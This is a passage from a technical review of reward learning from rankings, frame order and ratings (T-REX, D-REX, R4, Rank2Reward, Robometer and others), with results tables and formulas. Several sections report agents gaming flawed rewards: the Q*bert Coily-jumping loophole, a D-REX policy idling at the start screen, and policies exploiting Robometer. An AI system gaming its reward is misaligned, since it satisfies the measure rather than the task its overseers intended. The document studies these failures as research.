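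In the main experiments, Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from partly trained policies and ranked them by their true scores. The table compares the results with a control from a follow-up paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). In that control, the policy received 1 point for every time step instead of a learned reward.

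| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | 1 point per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 624 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, although each figure is the best of three training runs. This is less impressive because control agents rewarded only for staying alive, which contains no information about the game's aim, also beat the best demonstration in five of the seven games where they were tested. In Beam Rider, the control also beat T-REX. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence that T-REX learned something about the task, because a player can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing, and the control scored almost nothing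 there. T-REX also scored about three times as much as the control in Breakout.

In Hero, the one outright failure, the player has to find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. T-REX also did poorly on similar games when Brown and colleagues gave it demonstrations by human novices. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pac-Man, where the best novice scored 1,360. However, it beat the best novices in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball.

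On simulated robots, the learned policies often improved on the demonstrated style of movement but did not find a better style. From demonstrations of a two-legged robot crawling, T-REX produced a faster crawl that covered 46.9 units of distance, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration. A policy trained on the true reward covered 199. On the Ant task, T-REX covered only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration in the better set. The learned reward for Ant also correlated less strongly with the true reward.

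### The Q\*bert score

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its cubes while being chased by an enemy called Coily. T-REX scored 32,346, about 40 times as much as the best demonstration. But when Brown and colleagues checked the learned reward on games better than the demonstrations, its predictions matched the true scores poorly. They watched the policy play and found that it had learned to score points by repeatedly making Coily jump off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

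Others had already come across it. *Back to Basics* (2018), which tested a simple evolutionary algorithm on Atari, describes a player that jumps off the platform when the enemy is beside it. The enemy follows, and the points for killing it are enough to earn back the lost life. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, calls it a known bug but says the game never counts the jump as a lost life. In both accounts, the player can repeat the trick until the game reaches its time limit.

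T-REX may have found the trick simply because it lengthens the game. Before training the policy, Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through a function that outputs values between 0 and 1, so every extra step earned some reward. Training on a survival reward alone scored 17,074 in Q\*bert, which fits this explanation. A high true score is therefore weak evidence of a good reward model when the game has a loophole. T-REX had a related problem in Pong, where its reward favoured long games without a clear winner, much like the rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw when they stopped collecting labels early.

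### When the rankings are wrong

Rankings by true score contain no mistakes, so Brown and colleagues also tested rankings with errors. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, they started from a correct ranking of nine demonstrations and swapped adjacent ones at random. Performance held up until about 15% of pairs (five out of 36) were in the wrong order. These swaps are mild errors because they mostly misorder demonstrations of similar quality. Even correct rankings do not guarantee a good policy, as the counterexample by Kim and colleagues showed.

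Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared pairs of the Atari demonstrations. Each pair received six judgements, and T-REX learned from the most common answer. The paper's main text reports that these answers were 63% to 88% accurate, depending on the game, but its appendix lists Enduro at 58.6%. Learning failed completely in Enduro, where the score fell from 587 to nearly 0. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

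The share of wrong answers poorly predicted which games would score worse, so the finding that Hopper could be learned with 15% wrong is best read as a result about Hopper. In Beam Rider, 37% of the answers were wrong, but the policy scored 3,457, slightly more than with perfect rankings. In Pong, 20% were wrong and the score dropped from −2 to −13. In Q\*bert, 24% were wrong and the score doubled to 66,082, presumably because of the loophole. The survival reward again helps explain this, since a policy in Beam Rider can score well by staying alive even if its reward model has learned little.

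Brown and colleagues also did without a ranker. They took demonstrations saved at successive points in a policy's training and assumed that later ones were better. This order is roughly right for a system that is improving, though any single attempt may be worse than the one before. With the crawling robot, policies trained on three sets of demonstrations of increasing quality covered 51, 55 and 155 units, compared with 47, 62 and 143 using true rankings. Results for Hopper were somewhat worse on two of three sets, and with Ant the policy still failed to match the better demonstrations. The approach requires a record of someone learning, so it cannot be used on a collection of attempts by people of similar skill.

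### D-REX: making worse attempts on purpose

If better attempts are hard to identify, one can create worse ones instead. Brown and colleagues do this in D-REX, the main subject of the follow-up paper. A network learns to copy the demonstrator's actions, a technique called behavioural cloning. The program then runs the copy at several noise levels, each setting the fraction of actions chosen at random, and records the results. It ranks the recordings from least to most noisy, with the least noisy on top, and passes them to T-REX. For each Atari game, the researchers recorded 20 playthroughs at each of five noise levels, from 2% random actions to 100%.

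The ranking relies on the copied policy being better than random. Suppose that it picks the best action with probability b and that a random action is almost never the best one. If a fraction ε of its actions are random, the expected number of mistakes in T steps is

T × (1 − b × (1 − ε)).

With b = 0.6 and T = 1,000, the policy makes 400 mistakes without added noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. The calculation treats each step as independent, but a real mistake can lead to a situation the demonstrator never encountered. Brown and colleagues therefore measured the effect of noise in two robot tasks and seven games, and found that average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

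They also derived a condition under which a policy is guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator. If the learned reward is wrong by at most e in any state and γ is the discount factor, the demonstrator's return must fall short of the best possible return by more than

D + 2e / (1 − γ),

where D measures how much the states that the new policy visits differ from those that the best policy visits. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 to the required shortfall. The condition is easier to satisfy when the demonstrator is bad, since there is more room for improvement. It is hard to check in practice, because e is the largest error over all states, including those that no demonstration contains.

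A second result is that a few comparisons can greatly narrow down the reward if it is a weighted sum of known features. Each correct comparison rules out every set of weights that would reverse it. On average, a suitably random comparison rules out about half of the remaining sets, so seven would eliminate more than 99% of them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample comparisons this way without already knowing the true reward. They use noise to add variety instead, but 100 recordings of one imperfect player are much less varied than random comparisons would be.

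D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, losing only in Pong, where it scored −9.5 against the best demonstration's 14. It also used the Q\*bert loophole, scoring 22,544. The learned reward often gave a small positive amount just for staying alive, and the policy sometimes stayed at the start screen to collect it indefinitely. The researchers fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. Some policies would have done much worse without this fix, but it required the researchers to know in advance that doing nothing was bad.

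### R4: learning from ratings

Unlike the pairs that T-REX and D-REX use, ratings also record whether an attempt is good. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes R4, a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", numbered from 0 upwards. At each training step, R4 takes one clip from each rating class, adds up each clip's predicted rewards, and ranks the clips by their totals, with 0 for the lowest. The loss is the average squared difference between a clip's rank and its rating.

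If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and their predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. Completely reversing the order would give a loss of 2.67, so the loss penalises confusing bad with good more heavily than confusing neighbouring classes. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which leaves no gradient for training. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly as the totals change.

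Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rewards that minimise R4's loss are exactly those that put every pair of clips from different classes in the right order. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no mistakes, that the network can represent the true reward, and that the soft ranks equal the true ranks. They later relax the last condition, so that with three classes, for example, each soft rank may be off by up to about 0.45. Rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), an earlier method, lacks this guarantee because it pulls all clips in a class towards the same total reward, even when some are better than others. R4's guarantee covers only order, not the size of the gaps between classes.

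When ratings contain mistakes, the expected loss for a clip is

(rank − average rating)² + variance of the ratings,

and only the first term depends on the reward model. The model therefore learns the right order if better clips receive higher ratings on average. Suppose that people always rate a neutral clip 1, and rate a good clip 2 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%. The good clip still comes out ahead, with an average of 1.2. If the share of correct ratings fell below 50%, the order would reverse. The analysis leaves out a complication, which is that wrong ratings also affect which clips R4 samples together.

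On a simulated double pendulum, Kharyal and colleagues moved a share of the clips up or down by one rating class. R4 did about as well with 80% of the clips moved as RbRL did with 10%. The test covered only one task, and the errors were as likely to raise a rating as to lower it, which is close to the best case for averaging.

They also compared R4 with RbRL and three methods that learn from pairwise preferences, using synthetic labels on six robot tasks. R4 achieved significantly higher final returns than all four other methods in four of the tasks. Each method had the same number of labels, but the labels were not equally informative. In one walking task, the simulated rater initially sorted clips into 16 bands of true return, which can provide up to four bits per label, against one for a comparison. A comparison also requires a person to watch two clips, so counting labels understates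 the effort involved. It is therefore unclear how much of R4's advantage over the preference methods comes from its loss function. The comparison with RbRL is cleaner because both methods learn from the same kind of labels.

A closer match to the true reward did not always produce a better policy. In a running task, the rewards learned by PEBBLE, one of the preference methods, ranked behaviour much as the true reward did, with an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. R4's agreement was only 0.60, but its policy received an average reward of 748, compared with 464 for PEBBLE's. Each agreement score was measured on behaviour from that method's own training, so a learned reward can closely match the true reward on that behaviour and still not produce better behaviour.

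In a user study, eight people rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a hopping robot, or both, and the researchers used 100 ratings per person for each task. Participants could choose their own scale, and they used between 4 and 12 classes, some containing a single clip. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Policies trained with R4 still earned about twice the return of those trained with RbRL on the hopping task (1,410 against 724), and did better on the reaching task (−28 against −45, where 0 would be perfect). Participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale of 1 to 7. The study did not include pairwise comparisons, so it does not show whether they would have been harder to make or produced worse policies.

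### TROFI: rankings for a fixed dataset

The policies described so far all learned by trial and error in a simulator. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) train a policy only on recorded play, for cases where a games company has many recordings but no reward for them. They rank some of the recordings, fit a reward with T-REX, use it to label every recorded step, and train the policy on those labels. The training algorithm also penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones, which leaves the policy less room to exploit errors in the reward than the Q\*bert policy had.

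Sestini and colleagues simulated the rankings from true returns. Over 12 datasets of simulated robots, TROFI had an average normalised score of 84.8, compared with 82.7 for the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The 84.8 is based on the share of recordings that worked best to rank for each dataset. When they ranked the same share in every dataset, the average was 80.0 with all recordings ranked, 82.3 with half, 80.9 with a tenth and 80.3 with a twentieth. A twentieth was only ten recordings for one hopping dataset. The learned reward did about as well as the true one, or slightly worse, even with few rankings.

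It also tolerated some errors in the rankings. After the researchers randomly moved 20% of the ranked recordings to other positions, the score on one robot dataset fell only from 92.5 to 90.0. In a 3D city game it fell from 34.5 to 33.8, but this is weak evidence about the reward, because giving every step the same reward scored 33.1 and copying the recorded actions scored 33.8.

On some datasets the learned reward clearly beat the true one, as it had in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Sestini and colleagues traced this to the value function, which estimates future reward. On one dataset of a running robot, the correlation between its estimates and the actual future reward was 0.56 with the learned reward and 0.14 with the true one. Rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one improved performance, although rescaling should not change which policy is best. The learned reward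 was easier to learn from, but that does not make it a better description of the task.

On 12 datasets for a simulated robot hand, TROFI averaged 10.7, while copying the recorded actions averaged 58.9. Replacing the learned reward with the true one gave an average of 10.3, so the training algorithm probably caused the low score. A different algorithm raised the average to 49.0 with the learned reward.

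## Robot experiments: learning progress from the order of video frames

T-REX and D-REX need rankings of whole attempts, which a person must supply or a program must generate. For a progress reward, a video of one successful attempt is enough, because each frame counts as preferred to all earlier ones. A one-minute video at ten frames per second has 600 frames and yields about 180,000 labelled pairs. Brown and colleagues similarly ranked attempts by how late in training they occurred, but here the comparisons are between frames of one attempt.

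### Ultrasound scans that begin with a search

*Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (Burke, Lu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to demonstrations that consist mostly of searching. An ultrasound operator moves a probe around until a clear image appears, so most of a recording may show poor views. The usual method at the time, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a path becomes exponentially more likely as its total reward rises. It therefore tends to give a high reward to whatever appears often, including the poor views. Burke and colleagues assumed only that the operator generally improves the view over time. They sampled pairs of images from each demonstration and fitted a reward r so that σ(r(later) − r(earlier)) predicted which image came later.

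The fitted reward does not have to rise at every step. Suppose that a blurred view comes before a clear one in 80% of the sampled pairs and after it in 20%. The best-fitting difference between their rewards is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the blurred view gets the lower reward wherever it occurs. This works only if the model treats similar images alike. Burke and colleagues achieved this by compressing each image into a short numerical description and then using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs. When they trained a network without the compression objective, its reward rose almost steadily through each demonstration, so it measured little more than elapsed time.

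The first test of the method used a simulated grid where an agent had to find a target, with five demonstrations in each of 100 layouts. When the demonstrator went straight to the target, policies trained on the ranking reward earned 9.5 on average, compared with 9.6 for maximum entropy. When the demonstrator had to explore first, the ranking reward averaged 7.4 and maximum entropy averaged 3.3. A third method, which assumed that reward rises linearly with time, earned 2.8.

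In the test on a physical robot, the target was a lump of Blu Tack in a soft container of ultrasound gel. The researchers recorded ten demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm by hand, and drew 50,000 pairs of images from them. The robot then searched for the target 15 times with each of two rewards. On a scale built from human comparisons of the images, its final images scored an average of 0.25 with the ranking reward and 0.12 with the maximum entropy reward. The robot also missed the target more often with the maximum entropy reward. Part of the ranking reward's advantage may come from the amount of training data, because the maximum entropy method treats each demonstration as one data point and therefore had only ten.

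### Rank2Reward

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, turned frame order into a reward for reinforcement learning from camera images. They sample two frames from the same expert video and train a network u to minimise

−log σ(u(later frame) − u(earlier frame)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with time in place of a judge. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so they set the score of the starting frame to 0. The probability that frame s shows progress over the start is then

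p(s) = σ(u(s) − 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s))),

which is 0.5 at the start and approaches 1 as the task advances. The policy's reward is log p(s). A score of 2 gives a reward of −0.13 and a score of 5 gives −0.007, so the reward flattens near the end of the task. How soon it flattens depends partly on how long the network trains, because two frames of one video always come in the same order and such labels set no limit on the gap between their scores.

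The network is trained only on frames from successful demonstrations, so its output for other frames is unreliable. In a simulated maze with 20 demonstrations, Yang and colleagues showed that the network gave high scores to areas that no demonstration had entered, so an agent that moved towards higher scores would not necessarily reach the exit. They therefore penalise the policy for visiting states that are rare in the demonstrations.

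Let q(s) be how often the policy visits state s and e(s) how often the demonstrations do. The policy maximises

(average of log p(s)) − α × (average of log(q(s)/e(s))),

where both averages are over the states that the policy visits. The second average is a KL divergence, but it measures the distance from the demonstrations, not from a reference policy. The two terms combine into one average, of log p(s) + α log(e(s)/q(s)).

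Neither q nor e is known, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. Train it on equal numbers of frames from the demonstrations and the policy, and let D(s) be its probability that s came from a demonstration. The best possible classifier outputs D = e/(e + q), so D/(1 − D) = e/q. Substituting this gives the combined reward:

r(s) = log p(s) + α log(D(s) / (1 − D(s))).

Suppose α = 1 and a frame has a progress score of 0.9, but the policy visits it nine times as often as the demonstrations do. Then D = 0.1 and the reward is −0.11 − 2.20 ≈ −2.30. If the policy and the demonstrations visit another frame equally often, and its progress score is 0.6, then D = 0.5 and the reward is −0.51, so the policy learns to prefer that frame. Yang and colleagues keep retraining the classifier as the policy changes, but they take the policy's frames from a store of its past experience, so the ratio is approximate.

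They tested the method in simulation on eight tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. The method clearly beat the alternatives on four tasks, including hammering and opening a drawer, and roughly matched the best of them on two. On the other two, pushing an object and opening a door, it did worse than ROT, which rewards a robot for matching an expert's trajectory. Each result is an average of three training runs.

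Rank2Reward compares its method on a real robot arm with GAIL, an older method that rewards the robot only for visiting states that a classifier mistakes for the expert's. GAIL is roughly Rank2Reward without the ranking, so the comparison gives some idea of what frame order adds.

| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reaching | Distance from goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
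| Pushing | Distance from goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Pushing around an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
| Opening a drawer | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn | 79 | Failed |

The robot learned even the harder tasks in under two hours of practice. The gap is largest where the robot has to explore, which makes sense, because a classifier can detect that the robot is off the expert's path without indicating which way to go. However, the figures have no error ranges, and Yang and colleagues report that changes in the background can disrupt the classifier.

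### Does value rise along a successful path?

Yang and colleagues justify the method by assuming that the true reward is positive in every state. They infer that the value of a state, meaning the total future reward under the best policy, rises along a successful path. But without discounting, positive rewards make the value fall, because less reward remains after each step. If four steps remain and each has a reward of 1, the value goes from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0. The value rises if each step instead has a reward of −1, going from −4 to −3, −2, −1 and 0.

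Discounting can rescue the inference in some cases. With a discount factor γ, the value now is the current reward plus γ times the value at the next step, so value rises only if

(1 − γ) × (value at the next step) > current reward.

If γ = 0.9 and the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 100, the values are 75.6, 82.9, 91 and 100. The values rise because the final reward is large, and positive rewards alone would not be enough to make them rise.

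The mistake affects the justification but not the algorithm, since training uses only the order of the frames. The progress term also happens to have the right sign for tasks where an episode ends when the robot succeeds. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so log p acts as a penalty that shrinks as the task advances. A reward of p would give the robot 0.9 for each frame it stayed just short of the goal, while log p gives it −0.11. The classifier term can be positive, though, so the combined reward does not always discourage delay.

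### TimeRewarder: how far apart are two frames?

Frame order shows which of two frames is further along but not by how much. In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the signed distance between two frames as a fraction of the video. In a video of 101 frames, the distance from frame 30 to frame 50 is 0.2, and the reverse distance is −0.2. They justify this with a reward of −1 per step, under which the value of a state is minus the number of steps remaining and so rises along an expert's path.

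While the policy trains, the reward for each step is the predicted distance between the frames before and after it. Because steps are short, the researchers sample training pairs with a probability inversely proportional to the gap between the frames, so neighbouring frames are paired most often. This reward measures the change in progress, whereas Rank2Reward's measures the level reached. If the robot moves forwards and then back, the rewards for the two movements should roughly cancel.

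The reversed pairs serve as examples of going backwards, which expert videos otherwise lack. When Liu and colleagues trained only on forward pairs, performance dropped sharply on tasks where the robot often fails to grasp an object, because the model scored failed grasps as partial progress. In one failed attempt at opening a window, the robot made the right motion in mid-air without touching the handle. Rank2Reward's score rose anyway because the motion resembled a successful one, while TimeRewarder's rose only in a successful attempt, when the robot made contact.

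With 100 expert videos per task and eight training runs, TimeRewarder had the highest success rate on nine of ten Meta-World tasks, ahead of Rank2Reward. It also beat the benchmark's hand-written reward on nine. Liu and colleagues think the hand-written reward gives too little guidance before the robot touches the object. In the main comparison, the policy also received a large bonus whenever it completed the task. The results therefore show that a progress reward helps a robot succeed sooner when a separate signal detects that the task is complete.

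Videos of people helped when robot videos were scarce. On three tasks, combining 20 videos of people with a single robot demonstration worked much better than using either alone.

### Robometer: comparing whole attempts as well

Rank2Reward and TimeRewarder fit a new model for each task. Later researchers trained one model on many tasks and gave it each task's instruction in words. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) started from a vision-language model, which processes images and text, with 4 billion parameters, and trained it on more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot. For an expert demonstration, the progress label at frame t of T is t/T. A failed attempt can't be labelled this way because it may get most of the way and then go wrong, so earlier models of this kind made little use of failed attempts.

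Robometer learns from failures by comparing them with other attempts. During training it receives two videos of eight frames each, and learns to predict which better carries out the instruction. The fixed length stops it from judging by duration. The pairs come from three sources:

1. Two attempts at the same task with different outcomes, such as a success and a failure.
2. Two videos of different tasks, where only one matches the instruction. The other gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
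3. A clip of an expert and the same clip partly or wholly reversed. The progress labels fall during the reversed part.

Training minimises the sum of the losses for predicting progress, making these comparisons and recognising success. The network predicts the comparison as a separate output, rather than calculating it from the difference between two progress scores as in the Bradley–Terry model, so the preferred video may not end with the higher progress score. The comparisons can improve the progress scores only through the parts of the network that both outputs share.

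They do appear to improve them. Liang and colleagues tested versions of the model on 976 new recordings from three universities. The recordings covered five types of robot, as well as human hands, and three of these six were absent from the training data. The team measured how closely predicted progress followed time in successful videos, and how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts (Kendall's τ, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance).

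| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Success score minus failure score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

All three versions correlate with time about equally well, but the first barely separates success from failure. A high correlation with time in successful videos is therefore poor evidence that a progress reward will help a robot that is still failing.

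The researchers then used Robometer to improve an existing robot policy by reinforcement learning and to detect when the robot had succeeded. On a one-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With RoboReward, another reward model that scores attempts from 1 to 5, it reached 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Robometer takes only images as input, so it can miss a weak grip until the object falls, and policies have since learned to exploit it, as a later section describes.

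### RynnValue: seconds to completion

When progress is measured as a fraction of a video, halfway through a five-second task and halfway through a five-minute one both count as 0.5. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead predict the seconds remaining, using timestamps as labels. This let them train on more than 7,000 hours of recordings without comparing attempts or rescaling each task.

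A network trained on time labels can learn to predict them from the positions of the frames while hardly using their content. For example, if eight frames are two seconds apart and in order, the seconds remaining might be 14, 12, 10 and so on down to 0. To discourage this shortcut, Huang and colleagues sample frames at irregular intervals, often shuffle them, and stop the network from using its estimate for one frame when estimating another. They also train it to predict the signed time between adjacent frames, describe the video and recognise when the instruction does not match.

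On the recordings used to test Robometer, RynnValue ranked attempts with an average τ of 0.70, against 0.66 for Robometer. Without shuffling, its τ fell to 0.16, and with evenly spaced frames it fell to 0.21. These drops are much larger than the gap between the two models, so how the frames are presented seems to matter more than whether the labels are fractions or seconds. Adding tasks kept reducing the error on new tasks, while adding recordings of the same tasks soon stopped helping.

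To train a robot, Huang and colleagues charge it 1 for each step before success and add a shaping term:

κ × (γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)),

where Φ is minus the predicted seconds remaining and κ sets the strength. This is potential shaping, which in principle leaves the best policy unchanged, so errors in the prediction should slow learning more than they misdirect it. A person decides whether the robot has succeeded.

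Across four real tasks, with 20 trials each, policies trained on recorded attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time with RynnValue, 63.8% with Robometer and 22.5% with the step cost alone. When the robots practised as they learned, the success rates were 72.5%, 52.5% and 48.8%, respectively. RynnValue's advantage varied by task. With practice, robots placed a box in a drawer 70% of the time using RynnValue and 65% using Robometer, a difference of one trial.

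The drawer task also shows a risk of using such scores to select training data. The researchers used RynnValue to discard poor segments from a pool of demonstrations, then trained one policy to imitate the rest. Average success over the four tasks rose from 35% to 42.5%, but success on the drawer task fell from 40% to zero. The researchers suspect that the camera images did not show whether the grip was firm or whether the box was lined up, so the filter discarded useful segments.

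### Pauses, retries and setbacks

Progress labels based on elapsed time rise at a constant rate whether or not the task advances. If a robot pauses from the 20th to the 40th second of a one-minute video, its progress label climbs from 33% to 67% while the scene stays the same. If the robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the frames just after the drop get higher labels than those just before it. A failed first grasp also gets a higher label than the approach before it.

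A robot may have to make a detour, such as moving its hand away from an object to get a better grip. Ranking frames by time correctly treats the later frames as progress, whereas a reward based on resemblance to the finished scene could treat them as a step back. But ranking by time gives the same credit to a detour that served no purpose.

Some scenes also look the same at different stages. Liu and colleagues describe a hand that reaches into a drawer to leave an object and passes through the same position on the way in and on the way out. The hand is four steps from the end the first time and one step from the end the second, so a model that is given a single frame learns to predict the average, 2.5. They suggest giving the model several recent frames so that it can distinguish the two stages.

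This ambiguity limits how accurately anyone can judge progress from an image. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained a vision-language model on recordings from 24 sources to rate the progress shown in a frame on an eleven-point scale from 0 to 1, sometimes with the first frame for reference. The model matched the time label exactly in 13.9% of cases and came within 0.2 in 50.6%, up from 13.1% and 42.0% before training. Some of these errors may be faults in the labels, since the same scene can occur early in one video and late in another.

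Reversed clips give a model examples of falling progress, but they rarely look like real failures. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a real setback unfolds forwards in time. A reversed video of a robot picking up a cup shows the robot lowering the cup neatly and moving away, not letting it slip. Recordings of real failures are closer to what a learning robot does, but comparing a failed attempt with a successful one shows only that the failed attempt was worse overall, not when it went wrong. Some researchers have therefore begun to label individual moments within an attempt. The survey cites one method that learns from marked retries and another whose labels distinguish forward, backward and stalled movement.

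The survey sorts reward models by what their scores measure. It classes Rank2Reward and TimeRewarder as relative models, which predict which of two states is better. RynnValue estimates a temporal value, and Robometer is a hybrid because it predicts progress, success and preferences. To test such models, Liang, Lin and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of real robots, marking when each task condition was met and when it stopped being met. They included a control that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time.

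| Score | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Share of setbacks detected | Share of predicted setbacks that were real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Elapsed time | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RynnValue (4 billion parameters) | 0.46 | 0.42 | 51% | 15% |

The clock gets a perfect score on the first measure, which researchers often use to evaluate progress rewards. Robometer ranks attempts slightly better than RynnValue here, but Huang and colleagues found the reverse, so neither is clearly ahead. RynnValue detects about twice as many setbacks, but most of its alarms are false. About one change in ten was a setback, so random alarms would be right about 10% of the time, not much less often than either model's alarms.

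Robometer detected more than half of the cases in which the robot achieved something and then undid it. Objects put down in the wrong place were harder for most models to detect, because a wrong placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the best final scores are already good enough to choose between finished attempts or to filter data, but that no model they tested is reliable enough to reward a robot step by step.

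## Studies of how people compare behaviour

The standard method assumes that people comparing two segments of behaviour tend to choose the one with the larger partial return. But people may judge a segment partly by what the behaviour is likely to lead to. Experiments with synthetic labels cannot test the method's assumption because those labels are generated to follow it.

### Partial return or regret

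Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour. Let R be the partial return of a segment and V(s) the value of state s under the best policy. If actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V(first state) − (R + V(last state)).

The two assumptions about choice are then

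- partial return: P(A ≻ B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))
- regret: P(A ≻ B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

Suppose a van is five squares from its destination, each move has a penalty of 1, and the task ends on arrival. In segment A, the van drives two squares towards the destination. In segment B, it drives two squares away and picks up a coin worth 1, which is too little to make up for the detour.

| | A: towards | B: away, with coin |
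|---|---:|---:|
| Partial return | −2 | −1 |
| Value of first state | −5 | −5 |
| Value of last state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |

Under partial return, people would choose B 73% of the time. Under regret, they would choose A 95% of the time.

Knox and colleagues measure each action by its expected result when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket then has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins, while partial return is higher for buying a winning ticket than for not buying one.

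To test which assumption fits people better, the researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gives −50, and the road surface, coins and roadblocks give smaller rewards or penalties. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 for poor answers to a quiz about the rules and 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 provided 1,812 comparisons.

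Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did. Its average cross-entropy loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The two models gave the recorded choice a probability of roughly 56% and 54% respectively, so neither predicted individual answers reliably. Adding a constant rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve either model.

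Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model with a separate weight for each part of the regret formula. With the weights scaled so that partial return had a weight of 1, the last state's value had a weight of 0.94 and the first state's value had a weight of −0.53. In the same order, the weights would be 1, 1 and −1 for pure regret, and 1, 0 and 0 for pure partial return. Participants gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as to what it earned on the way, but they gave its starting position only about half the weight that regret requires.

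With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher.

Even this result overstates how well partial return works, because the researchers had collected extra comparisons to help it. In their first batch, the two segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before the task ended. Adding 2 to the reward for every move therefore doesn't change partial return's predictions of which segment people prefer, but it turns a penalty of 1 per move into a reward of 1, so the best policy is never to finish the task. With the first batch alone, partial return produced policies worse than random movement, while regret still produced near-optimal ones. Knox and colleagues proved that if a person compares segments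 by regret, unlimited comparisons always determine which policies are best, even if the person never makes a mistake.

Regret is harder to compute because it depends on the best behaviour under a reward that is still being fitted. The researchers approximated it using a set of policies computed in advance, which is practical on a small grid. They had also taught participants the reward and kept only about a third of them after filtering, so the result describes people who understood the task well.

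### When the fitted reward is an advantage function

Most researchers assume that people compare segments by partial return, whether or not they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what a program that makes this assumption learns from people who judge by regret, in a follow-up paper titled *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The advantage of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and then behaving optimally, minus the value of the current state. It is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so advantages take the place of rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. The program fits a number to each step and treats it as a reward, but the number is an estimate of the advantage.

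If the estimate is exact, the mistake is harmless. No action scores above 0, and every state has an action that scores exactly 0, so a policy gets the highest possible total only by always taking a best action. Using the advantage as a reward is a case of potential shaping, described earlier, with Φ equal to V. It can also speed up learning, because the immediate reward shows whether an action was good. In simulated grids, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward. It would be simpler to skip this training and take the action with the highest advantage.

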